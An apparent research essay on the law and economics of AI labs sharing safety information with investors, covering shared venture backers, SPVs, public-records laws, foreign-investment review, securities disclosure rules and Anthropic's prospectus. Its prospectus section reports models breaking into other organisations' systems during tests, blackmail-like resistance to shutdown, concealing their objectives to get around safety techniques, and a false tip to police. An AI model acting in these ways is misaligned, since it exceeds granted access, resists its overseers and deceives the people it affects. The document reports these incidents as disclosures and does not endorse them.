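Venture firms used to back one company in a new field and considered it a conflict of interest to invest in a direct competitor. Many have dropped this custom for AI labs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that at least 95 investors have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, about a third of Anthropic's investors and two fifths of OpenAI's. They include Sequoia, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also own stakes in both labs and sell them computing services or chips.

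SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Sequoia, already an investor in OpenAI and xAI, was moving to back Anthropic too. In February, Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, would put more than $200 million into Anthropic.

In a sworn statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that investors in its 2024 funding round were free to back rival labs. He said OpenAI had warned those with continuing access to its confidential information that they could lose that access if they did. SiliconANGLE reports that he called this an industry-standard protection. *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, a summary of the court filings on the anonymous site Ithildin, adds that the condition applied to "non-passive investments" in competitors.

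If "non-passive" means a board seat or real influence over the rival, a fund could own a small stake in Anthropic and continue to receive OpenAI's information. Similarly, under the NVCA template, a financial investor does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of the rival and has no right to appoint a director there. The template also protects funds from claims over their investments in competing companies, as long as they comply with the confidentiality clause.

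Other investors have asked for permission to back rival labs. Sound Ventures, the talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, had already invested in OpenAI and got both chief executives' agreement before backing Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Such permission allows a fund to own both stakes but does not prevent the same partner from reading both labs' reports.

Such a fund could leak information without sharing a document. A partner who has read that OpenAI found a way to detect deception in its models with little compute might ask Anthropic's researchers whether they have tried something similar. The partner may not remember where the idea came from, and OpenAI would struggle to prove a breach.

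Research on ordinary startups suggests that information does reach competitors through shared investors. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) studied every relationship between young companies and their venture investors in the minimally invasive surgical device industry over 22 years. Companies that shared an investor with a competitor were less innovative. The difference varied with the investor's opportunity and motive to pass on information, which fits the idea that rivals were learning the companies' plans. But the researchers did not observe anyone passing on a secret, and companies that share an investor may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

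Eldar and Grennan (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*. Starting with Delaware in 2000, several US states allowed companies to waive certain claims against investors and directors who pursue competing business opportunities. Because the states acted at different times, Eldar and Grennan could compare startups affected by the change with those not yet affected. After the change, venture firms made more investments within the same industry. Startups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to be sold successfully or go public.

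The two results may be compatible. Eldar and Grennan trace the benefit mainly to investors who sit on several boards, and think these directors carry useful information between companies. Both studies therefore suggest that information moves between companies, but they differ on whether this harms them. An average startup may gain more from this than it loses, while a company with an unusually valuable secret loses overall. The leading labs look more like the company with the valuable secret, at least for unreleased models and new test methods.

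The comparison with labs is loose, however. Venture investors in a small medical-device company often sit on its board and know its plans well. Most of the 300 investors in Anthropic had no such role, so their opportunity to leak depends on what the lab sends them.

### Buyers behind an SPV

When investors buy in through an SPV, a lab may not know who they are and so cannot judge whether they own a rival. The newsletter OnlyCFO describes SPVs that buy into other SPVs, which buy into further ones. Each layer adds another manager who has to pass on the duty of confidentiality. The final buyer could be someone with no ties to the industry, a rival's engineer or a company acting for a foreign government.

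Both labs have tried to close this route. In July, OpenAI (2025) said that nobody may transfer its shares, directly or indirectly, without its written consent. It listed SPV interests among the offers it does not endorse, along with digital tokens and "forward" contracts, which promise shares or their value at a later date. It warned that an unauthorised sale would have no economic value to the buyer. In February, Anthropic (2026) went further and said it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock at all. Any transfer without its board's approval is void, and the buyer does not become a stockholder.

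The labs repeated these warnings on May 11, 2026. *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, presented them as close to an admission that the boom in private AI shares had a weak legal basis.

Both labs had previously accepted money through SPVs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in 2024 the venture firm Menlo Ventures gathered many small investors into a $750 million vehicle to invest in Anthropic, and that Thrive Capital set up a similar one for OpenAI. In such a vehicle, the lab deals with one known manager. If Menlo reads a safety report and forwards none of it, Menlo counts as one holder in the formula, no matter how many people's money it manages.

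The restrictions control who owns shares and affect leaks only indirectly. A buyer whose purchase is void has no right to information from the lab, but also hasn't promised the lab confidentiality. Someone selling an unauthorised stake also has a motive to show buyers confidential papers, to prove that their access is real. Revenue figures would be better proof than a list of security weaknesses. The lab's simplest protection is to forbid an SPV's manager to forward the safety report to anyone, and perhaps to let the manager read it without keeping a copy.

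### Public pension funds and universities

Some limited partners, such as state pension funds and public universities, may have to disclose information even if they want to keep it secret. They have to answer requests under public-records laws, and a promise of confidentiality does not override those laws. In 2002, for example, courts ordered public investors to release the returns of individual venture funds.

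Sequoia reacted more strongly than most when the University of Michigan disclosed the performance of its Sequoia funds in February 2003 to comply with state law. It asked the university to withdraw as an investor, reversed that decision and then changed its mind again in July, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Sequoia Chopping Off UC Venture Ties* (2003). Sequoia also wanted Michigan to sell its stakes in the six Sequoia funds it had invested in since 1992, but Buyouts reports that the university declined.

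A union and the San Jose Mercury News had sued the University of California for its investment records, and on July 24 a judge ordered the university to release the returns. In August Sequoia dropped the university from its latest fund. The university had received more than $508 million from Sequoia over the years on investments of $110 million. Michael Moritz, a Sequoia partner, wrote to the university's treasurer that the firm had to look for clients who could assure it that its information would stay confidential.

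Sequoia's concern was partly about its own returns. Xconomy's *Kleiner & Sequoia's Fund Returns Could be Exposed in CA Lawsuit* (2013) quotes a 2003 letter in which the firm complained that attractive performance figures draw "hot money seeking quick returns". But many venture firms feared that their startups' secrets would be disclosed next. *Venture Funds' Best-Kept Secret* (Grimes, 2004) quotes a lawyer for the industry who warned that releasing a startup's technology and strategy to competitors could kill it. Michigan, Colorado and Virginia changed their laws to protect more of this information. Michigan's new law still required the university to name the startups in its venture funds and to publish combined returns once a year.

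Some venture investors thought the fear was exaggerated. Gerry Langeler of OVP Venture Partners pointed out that Oregon's public pension fund had published returns for years with little negative effect. He also noted that a fund can refuse to give clients anything it does not want made public. Xconomy saw no evidence that disclosure had badly harmed other venture firms. Both arguments concern a fund's returns, though, and offer little evidence about what would happen if a startup's technical secrets got out.

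Sequoia and another venture firm, Kleiner Perkins, later let the University of California invest on condition that it did not receive figures for the returns of individual funds. Reuters requested those figures anyway, and a court ordered the university to try to get them from the firms. An appeal court overturned that order in December 2013 because the law does not require an agency to collect records it does not have. The University of California's *UC not required to produce documents it doesn't have* adds that the university still received detailed information on the companies in each fund, which state law exempts from disclosure.

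The conflict faded slowly. In 2004 the University of Texas's investment company refused to invest with venture firms that would not allow disclosure of their returns. Axios' *The end of venture capital's disclosure fight* (2020) reports that the university's endowment first committed money to a Sequoia fund in 2020.

In a study that Gelfand describes, Abuzov, Gornall and Strebulaev measured the cost to public investors by comparing public and private limited partners before and after the court rulings. Public investors' exposure to the top 20 venture firms fell by about half. The estimated loss was $1.6 billion in returns, and would have been $4.3 billion if public investors had not regained access indirectly through funds that invest in other funds. Only the best-performing firms shut them out. These firms had plenty of other investors to choose from, and did not care more about privacy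 than other firms did.

The leading labs are in a similar position, so they could probably insist that funds keep safety reports from public limited partners, which, as Strebulaev put it, can't disclose information they don't have. The NVCA template already has optional wording for this, which lets the company's board identify investors that may be subject to records laws and denies information rights to those that buy shares directly through a larger investor's allocation.

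Public records requests could expose a safety report, but a lab can avoid this fairly easily. State laws generally exempt trade secrets, and many now protect details of the companies in a venture fund. But the exemptions differ between states, and a plain incident count may not qualify as a trade secret. To be safe, a lab has to assume that a public university may have to release whatever it receives.

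### Foreign investors

Giving a foreign investor access to confidential information can cause legal trouble even if nothing leaks. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can review even small stakes in businesses that deal in critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data about US citizens. A lab could be one of these businesses because of its technology or the personal data users share with its models.

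The committee can review a foreign investment in such a business, even if the investor has no control over the company, when the investor gains access to material non-public technical information, a board seat, the right to observe board meetings, or a part in important decisions about the technology or the data. The committee can then demand conditions, and the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

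For critical technologies, the regulations define this technical information as non-public knowledge needed to design, develop, test or produce them. The definition excludes financial information about the company's performance. The rule probably would not cover a statement in the twenty-page report that OpenAI had three serious incidents and repaired the causes. It might cover a detailed description of how OpenAI tests an unreleased model, because the definition includes knowledge needed for testing.

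NVCA acknowledges that the boundary is unclear and suggests that some companies may prefer to give foreign investors only financial information. That protects the company, but it leaves foreign investors with no safety information, even conclusions that would be harmless to share. This matters for AI labs because Anthropic's investors include Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds.

A fund's status can also change after it invests. NVCA gives the example of a fund that becomes foreign by hiring a partner who is a foreign citizen. A lab that sends detailed reports every quarter would therefore have to check its recipients more than once.

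### What has leaked so far

Financial figures about private labs reach the press fairly often. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which pieced together the company's accounts from public reports before its listing, gives first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion. The Wall Street Journal first published that number, from figures Anthropic had shared with investors. Anthropic had also projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the following quarter.

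So information meant for investors did get out, but an investor may not have been the source. A banker or an employee could have supplied the figures, and a company about to sell shares may be glad to see good results in a newspaper. Still, people close to these deals do talk. The Philadelphia Inquirer's account of Oseary's dealings with the two labs came from someone who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private.

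Investors also leak information by accident. According to Axios, part of the secrecy around venture returns in the early 2000s ended with a typing error, or "fat finger incident", at a public pension fund in California.

There is no well-known case of a lab's test results, incident records or security details reaching a rival or the press through an investor. This is weak evidence that investors wouldn't leak, because labs have given most of them little safety information and a rival that received some would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

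The closest thing to an example is an allegation against Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it when it was a nonprofit. According to Ithildin, OpenAI claimed in August 2025 court papers that he had used his standing as a former contributor to obtain confidential information while secretly building xAI. This is one side's claim in a bitter lawsuit, and Musk's position differed from that of a fund with an NDA. But labs do fear that a backer will become a competitor, as OpenAI alleges happened here.

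Leaks by employees are easier to document than leaks by investors. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese companies. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI obtained xAI's secrets by hiring its staff.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared a document about safety and security preparations with three outside researchers for comments, after removing sensitive material.

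Suppliers are another source of leaks. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an intruder had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites, and had taken the names and email addresses of some business customers. The intruder did not get any safety reports, but OpenAI had no control over the system that failed. Outside evaluators, who see far more of a lab's safety work than investors do, have also had security failures.

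These cases do not show that an employee is more likely to leak than an investor, because labs have thousands of employees, who see much more and can take it to a new job. A lab deciding whether to brief its investors needs to know how much risk they would add. Suppose 300 employees can already read a report and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year. The risk of a leak is already about 78%, and sharing the report with ten funds, each as likely to leak as an employee, adds about one percentage point. If just twelve employees know a secret, the same ten funds raise the risk from about 6% to 10%. A lab that circulates an incident summary widely among its staff therefore has little reason to withhold it from a few funds for fear of leaks. That fear is more reasonable for an exploit or a new test method that only a handful of people know.

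## When does the law let a lab withhold safety information from investors?

US law usually lets a lab withhold safety information from its investors, even if it trusts them not to leak it. Federal securities law does not require a company to tell shareholders everything that affects the value of their shares. The law intervenes mainly when a lab misleads people who are buying its shares, or when it offers shares to the public and must answer a set list of questions. Trade secrecy can be a valid reason to withhold information, but a lab cannot use it to excuse a misleading statement.

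### Contracts and inspection rights in a private lab

The fund that asked for test results, an incident log and a security review would first look at its contract. If the contract follows the NVCA template, the lab can withhold any information it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. A lab would struggle to justify withholding the names of its outside evaluators on that basis. But to challenge the refusal, the fund would have to sue a company whose next funding round it probably hopes to join.

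Under many versions of this clause, the company can't withhold information as a trade secret if an NDA in a form it accepts already covers that information. A fund that has signed such an NDA has a fair argument that the lab must disclose the information. The lab may reply that it never accepted that NDA for material this sensitive. It can also withhold communications with its lawyers under a separate carve-out. A large investor can avoid the dispute by negotiating a specific right, such as a quarterly safety briefing, before it invests.

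Sharing a trade secret under an NDA does not by itself end its legal protection, but some US courts have refused protection after a time-limited NDA expired. A lab that shares a new test method should therefore make the duty of confidentiality last as long as the method remains a trade secret.

A stockholder also has some rights that don't depend on the contract. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporation law lets a stockholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. The statute used to leave "books and records" undefined, and courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court ordered Palantir, then a private company, to give emails to an investor because it had handled the relevant business informally.

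Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The statute now lists the records a stockholder can normally see, chiefly the company's charter and bylaws, board minutes, the materials directors received in connection with a decision, and three years of annual financial statements. The stockholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The company can redact unrelated passages and require confidentiality. A court can order more if the company never kept basic records such as minutes. Otherwise, the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the extra records are essential.

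Investors therefore normally can't obtain an incident log that stays with the safety team. They can probably obtain a summary of the log that directors read before approving a model's release, even if it contains trade secrets, though the lab could insist that they keep it confidential.

Board records can be enough to bring a safety case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell used them to argue that the directors had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. A lab's stockholder could also search board records for signs that the directors had discussed failed tests. But a stockholder who wants to inspect records to investigate wrongdoing needs some evidence of it first, and wanting to know more about safety would not be enough. People who invest through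 an SPV usually have no right to inspect the lab's records, because the SPV is the stockholder.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which Delaware law requires to balance profit against a stated public purpose. At least once every two years, they must also send their stockholders a statement on how well they have served that purpose, with factual information measured against standards the board has chosen. Anthropic's prospectus gives its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so its statement could hardly avoid discussing safety. But the board can choose standards that reveal little.

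### Half-truths and silence

The main federal rule against securities fraud, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, covers any purchase or sale of shares, including a private funding round. It forbids false statements about material facts, and it forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes something the company said misleading. The rule has no exception for trade secrets.

Theranos, a private blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million from investors. At her criminal trial in 2021, its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, testified that Theranos hadn't disclosed that it ran tests on modified commercial machines because the modifications were trade secrets. The jury still convicted her of defrauding investors, on charges of wire fraud and conspiracy. It had also heard about many other false claims, so the verdict doesn't show whether it rejected this explanation. The SEC had already brought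 a securities fraud case over the same conduct.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure silence. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply reduce demand for this oil from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its reports. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investment firm, sued, arguing that SEC rules had required Macquarie to discuss the trend and that the omission was therefore fraud.

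The Court unanimously disagreed. Under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, an investor can't sue over a pure omission, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. The investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. The SEC can still act against a listed company that leaves out information the SEC's rules require.

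A prospectus has to meet a stricter standard. Section 11 of the Securities Act applies to the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, and covers both half-truths and omissions of material facts the company was required to state. SEC rules require the company to discuss the main risks of the investment and any known trends likely to affect its results, so silence on those subjects can be unlawful. Unlike a Rule 10b-5 claim, a section 11 claim against the company doesn't require proof of intent to deceive or recklessness. Directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

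Suppose a lab raising money tells investors that its testing is "rigorous". Two weeks earlier, a model it plans to sell failed a test by giving usable help with a cyberattack despite its safeguards. The lab doesn't mention this, because the test is new and a rival could copy it.

The word "rigorous" alone would probably not make the lab liable. Courts often dismiss such praise as too vague for an investor to rely on. It is also an opinion. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a section 11 case, held that an honest opinion misleads only if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A failed test doesn't contradict a claim of rigour, since rigorous tests ought to catch some dangerous models. The lab risks liability when it says something more specific.

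| What the lab tells investors | What it leaves out | Private funding round | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about testing | The failed test | Probably lawful, unless the contract required disclosure | Unlawful if SEC rules required the lab to disclose the failure |
| "Our testing is rigorous" | The failed test | Probably lawful | Probably not misleading, but the failure may still belong among the risks |
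| "We release a model only after it passes our tests" | The lab released the model anyway | Unlawful if the lab knew or was reckless | Unlawful even if the author made an honest mistake |
| "A future model could fail our tests" | One already has | Probably a half-truth | Probably a half-truth |

The table assumes the failure is material. It might not be if the lab repaired the safeguard in a day and the launch went ahead on time.

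The last row reflects a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018 Alphabet referred investors to earlier warnings that privacy failures could harm its business, but did not mention that Google had already found a flaw in its Google+ network that had exposed users' data. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit revived a shareholder lawsuit over the omission, holding that a warning about something that might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

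A lab can comply with the law without giving up the trade secret. It could tell investors that an unreleased model recently failed a cybersecurity test and that the launch depends on a fix, while leaving out the test's tasks and method. It could also drop its claim about testing. Investors in a private round often want the company to guarantee in the contract that its statements are complete as well as true. That guarantee lets them sue for breach of contract without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

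### Contracts, cyber incidents and private briefings after listing

A listed lab must file its important contracts with the SEC, where anyone can read them. It can redact a term that is not material and is the kind of information it treats as confidential. Since 2019 companies have been able to do this without asking first, although SEC staff may demand the full text and a justification. In a contract for computing power, a lab could remove the names of security staff or the technical layout of a data centre. It could not use this rule to remove a material term, such as a supplier's right to end the contract after a serious safety incident, even if the term was a trade secret.

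Under a separate SEC rule adopted in 2023, a listed company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and must not unreasonably delay that decision. The report covers the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company. The company may leave out technical details of its systems, their weaknesses or its planned response if disclosing them would hamper the repair. It can also delay the report if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

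If someone stole a listed lab's model weights, the lab would probably have to report the theft but not how the thief got in. The reporting rule covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them, so it may not cover a model that breaks into another organisation's systems during a test, or one that fails a biological weapons test. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) describes another incident that may fall outside the rule, in which, according to Philadelphia police, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. The lab may still have to discuss such events in its next quarterly or annual report if they have become a material risk.

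Nasdaq, the exchange on which Anthropic applied to list its shares, has a broader rule. Listed companies must publish material information promptly, but they may wait if they can keep the information confidential and publishing it would hurt their plans. Investors generally cannot sue over a breach of an exchange's rules, so this rule puts less pressure on a lab than securities law does.

The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) limits private briefings. A listed company that deliberately gives material information to a professional investor, or to a shareholder who is likely to trade, must publish it at the same time, unless the recipient has expressly promised confidentiality. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, normally within 24 hours. The regulation does not restrict what a lab tells a government agency or an outside evaluator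 that has no role in the market.

Suppose Anthropic tells a pension fund under an NDA that a failed safety test will delay its next model by three months. If the fund sold its shares the next day, it would be using confidential information to pass a loss on to the buyers. US law treats this as insider trading when the seller breaches a duty of trust, and under an SEC rule, a promise of confidentiality creates that duty. The fund must therefore stop trading the shares until Anthropic announces the delay or the information no longer matters.

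A promise of confidentiality may not by itself bar an investor from trading, although the SEC's rule suggests it does. In 2004 the chief executive of Mamma.com, a search company, told the investor Mark Cuban that it was about to sell new shares, and Cuban sold his entire stake before the announcement. A judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009 because he thought Cuban must also have agreed not to trade, not just to keep the secret. An appeal court revived the case without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A careful lab therefore asks the investor to promise in writing both to keep the information confidential and not to trade on it.

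A fund that tracks a stock index can hardly accept these terms, because it has to trade whenever the index changes or its clients move money. An actively managed fund may also prefer not to receive the information. However, a briefing restricts trading only if it contains material information. Test methods are often immaterial, so a lab can sometimes explain them to shareholders in private. Test results may be material, and the lab usually has to publish important ones or require the shareholders it tells to stop trading.

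### What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is an example of what a lab discloses under these rules when it goes public. The most detailed passage reported from it describes break-ins during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to the company, four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In one case, a model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more login details, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

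This gives an investor the sequence of events and the company's conclusion without the information an attacker would need to repeat the break-in. Anthropic had already published reports on such incidents in July and September, so including them gave up little secrecy. If it had left them out while warning that its models might one day cause such harm, it would have repeated Alphabet's mistake.

Other passages are more general but also describe past events. ABC News quoted Anthropic's statement to investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The company also disclosed that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. According to Mills, it acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, such as attempting to resist being shut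 down.

An investor can learn from these sentences that the problems are real, but not how common they are. The quoted wording would fit a safeguard that users got around twice or one that they get around every day. It also leaves out whether the blackmail-like behaviour occurred in an artificial test or in ordinary use, which would matter a good deal to a customer.

Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. It said its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". The models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a badly behaved model used internally could introduce weaknesses into later ones. Anthropic added that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to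 cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills quotes another warning that the models' capabilities may improve faster than Anthropic's ability to develop and apply safety measures for them.

The risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, by Axios's count. Its length is only weak evidence of openness, because specific warnings help to protect a company if investors later sue, so lawyers have good reason to include as many as they can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of model behaviour as ordinary business matters and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". The rules do little to prevent this, because they require the company to describe material risks but don't specify how alarmed it should sound. They also don't require it to publish test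 scores or an incident log.

### When forced publication takes a lab's property

Legislators could require labs to publish more, but the government may then have to compensate them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on its pesticides, and a 1978 law allowed the agency to publish some of it. The Court held that publishing data submitted from 1972 to 1978 could be a taking, because federal law had then promised confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret. Publishing data submitted after the 1978 law was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the agency might publish it and submitted it anyway to get permission to sell pesticides. Even for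 the earlier data, the Court did not block publication, but left Monsanto to claim compensation.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the company had what lawyers call a reasonable investment-backed expectation of secrecy. Hattingh notes that lower courts have sometimes found one without any explicit promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand if this could reduce risks to public health. The state had not promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court thought they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their recipes secret.

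A lab would find it hard to use this argument against the rules for a prospectus, because it chooses to sell shares to the public and knows the rules beforehand, much as Monsanto knew the rules after 1978. A new law ordering private labs to publish their old incident logs would raise a harder question, since the labs wrote those logs expecting to keep them private. A duty to show the logs to a regulator would be easier to defend if the regulator had to keep them secret.

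Hattingh worries that states are creating the expectation themselves. When a transparency law lets labs redact every trade secret, a lab can later argue that it relied on that promise when it built its business. He would let labs redact trade secrets only if the public doesn't need the information to understand catastrophic risks. California already excludes some health and safety data from trade-secret protection, and a proposed federal law on AI liability would shield a developer only if any trade secrets it redacted were unrelated to the product's safety.

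### xAI's challenge to California

The first big test for AI is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's training-data law. Unlike SB 53, it has no exception for trade secrets. Hattingh (2026) examined xAI's two claims about its property in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* in January, before any court had ruled.

The more aggressive claim is that the law takes xAI's secrets outright, as if the state had seized land. Hattingh knew of no case in which a trade-secret owner had won on this theory. xAI would have to show that a high-level summary reveals the secret itself, not just clues to it. For example, a developer can disclose that it filters its data without explaining a new filtering method.

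Courts decide the second claim with a more familiar test, which weighs the economic damage to the company, the law's purpose and whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy. xAI argues that nobody warned it of such a rule when it began its work. Hattingh replies that California has long required disclosures about products such as pesticides and cleaning fluids, and that a new industry can't point to a long tradition of secrecy about training data. He concedes that the law's retroactive coverage of models released since January 2022 is harder to defend, because a company can't withdraw from a market it has already served. He also accepts that confidential disclosure to a regulator might meet part of the public's need.

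In its appeal, xAI called the March ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals which data to collect. California's lawyers answer that xAI still hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked them where the state's power to demand information ends.

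Much of the appeal concerns free speech rather than property. xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak and so must meet the strictest constitutional test, while the state regards the summaries as ordinary facts about a product. The appeals court is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, so a win for the company would not settle the property question. Meanwhile, the district court has paused the case, and developers must still publish their summaries.

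SB 53 looks safer from a similar challenge. Hattingh points out that it aims to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar damage, where the public interest is stronger, and that it already exempts trade secrets. Because of that exemption, investors who rely on the published documents may never see the details they most want.

### The UK and the EU

Companies listed in the UK or the EU have a wider duty to disclose news between their regular reports. They must publish inside information as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, non-public information that is likely to have a significant effect on the share price. The duty resembles Nasdaq's rule, but it is law, and financial regulators can fine companies that breach it. It applies to any kind of event, not only to specific categories such as cyberattacks. If a London-listed lab learned that its model had broken into another company's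 systems, and the news was likely to move the lab's share price, the lab would have to publish it.

A trade secret doesn't remove this duty, but the company can delay publication to protect its legitimate interests as long as it keeps the information confidential. In the UK, the delay must also be unlikely to mislead the public. In the EU, the condition since June 2026 has instead been that the information doesn't contradict the company's latest public statements on the same subject. A lab could probably delay briefly while it fixed a dangerous flaw. The delay would be harder to justify if the lab had just told investors that its models were secure. If the news leaked, the lab would have to publish at once.

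## What does secrecy cost investors and the labs themselves?

A lab may lawfully keep a failed test secret, but investors who suspect bad news will pay less for its shares. This lowers the price for careful labs that are only protecting a trade secret as well as for careless ones. Studies of listed companies suggest that secrecy lowers share prices and that some companies use it to hide bad news. The effect is probably smaller for a leading AI lab than for most companies, because so many investors want its shares.

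### Why silence lowers the price

If disclosure cost nothing, hardly any company would stay silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the reason, which economists call unravelling, with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the average among the rest is 2.9, so anyone above 2.9 does better by revealing theirs too. That lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45, which leads more of them to reveal their grades, until only those with the lowest average have nothing to gain by doing so.

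In practice, companies withhold a lot of information. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia explained this with a proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because rivals can use what it discloses. In the simple version that Smith teaches at Stanford, investors care only about average returns, not risk.

Suppose company values, v, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and disclosure costs any company the same amount, c. A company that discloses ends up worth v − c. Investors can't tell the silent companies apart, so they pay the average value of the whole group for each one. Only companies below some threshold, v\*, stay silent, which makes that average v\*/2. A company therefore discloses if v − c is at least v\*/2. For the company exactly at the threshold, the two choices are equally good:

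v\* − c = v\*/2, so v\* = 2c

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Companies that stay silent | Price of a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The lowest 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | The lowest 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 or more | All of them | 0.5 |

If disclosure costs 0.2, a company worth 0.3 has an honest reason to stay silent, because it would be left with 0.1 after disclosing but is priced at 0.2 if it says nothing. But investors also pay 0.2 for a silent company worth 0.02, ten times its value. An investor who bought every silent company would break even, because the overpriced and underpriced ones cancel out. There are only a few leading AI labs, so an investor in one of them can't count on losses being offset in this way.

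Secrecy also weakens a company's incentive to improve. If a company raises its value from 0.1 to 0.3 but keeps this secret because disclosure would do it more harm than good, its price doesn't change. A lab in this position would have to pay for better safeguards without any help from its investors.

Now suppose the cost of disclosure falls from 0.2 to 0.05 because the companies find a cheaper method that investors still believe, such as an outside examiner's signed confirmation. Only the lowest 10% now stay silent. The company worth 0.3 discloses and keeps 0.25. Companies worth more than 0.25 gain from the change, while those worth less lose, because they used to get 0.2 by staying silent and now get less whether or not they disclose. So if a lab opposes a cheap and credible form of disclosure, investors have some reason to suspect bad news, though the lab may just doubt that its secrets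 would be safe.

### Where safety information breaks the assumptions

Verrecchia's model assumes that investors know the company has the information, but they often don't know whether a lab has run a safety test. Smith also teaches a rival model, published by Ronald Dye in 1985, in which a silent company may have nothing to report. Disclosure is free in this model, yet companies with bad news can still stay silent because investors can't distinguish them from companies with no information.

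If values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there is a 50% chance that a company has no information, the lowest 41% of informed companies stay silent. If the chance is 10%, the lowest 24% do. An investor who gets a lab to list the tests it has run therefore makes it much harder for the lab to hide poor results by staying silent, even if the investor never sees a score.

Both models also assume that what a company discloses is true. Smith notes that an audit or the threat of a lawsuit may ensure this. But a lab's claim that its AI model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons is harder to check than a sales figure, and the lab may be honestly mistaken because its test missed something.

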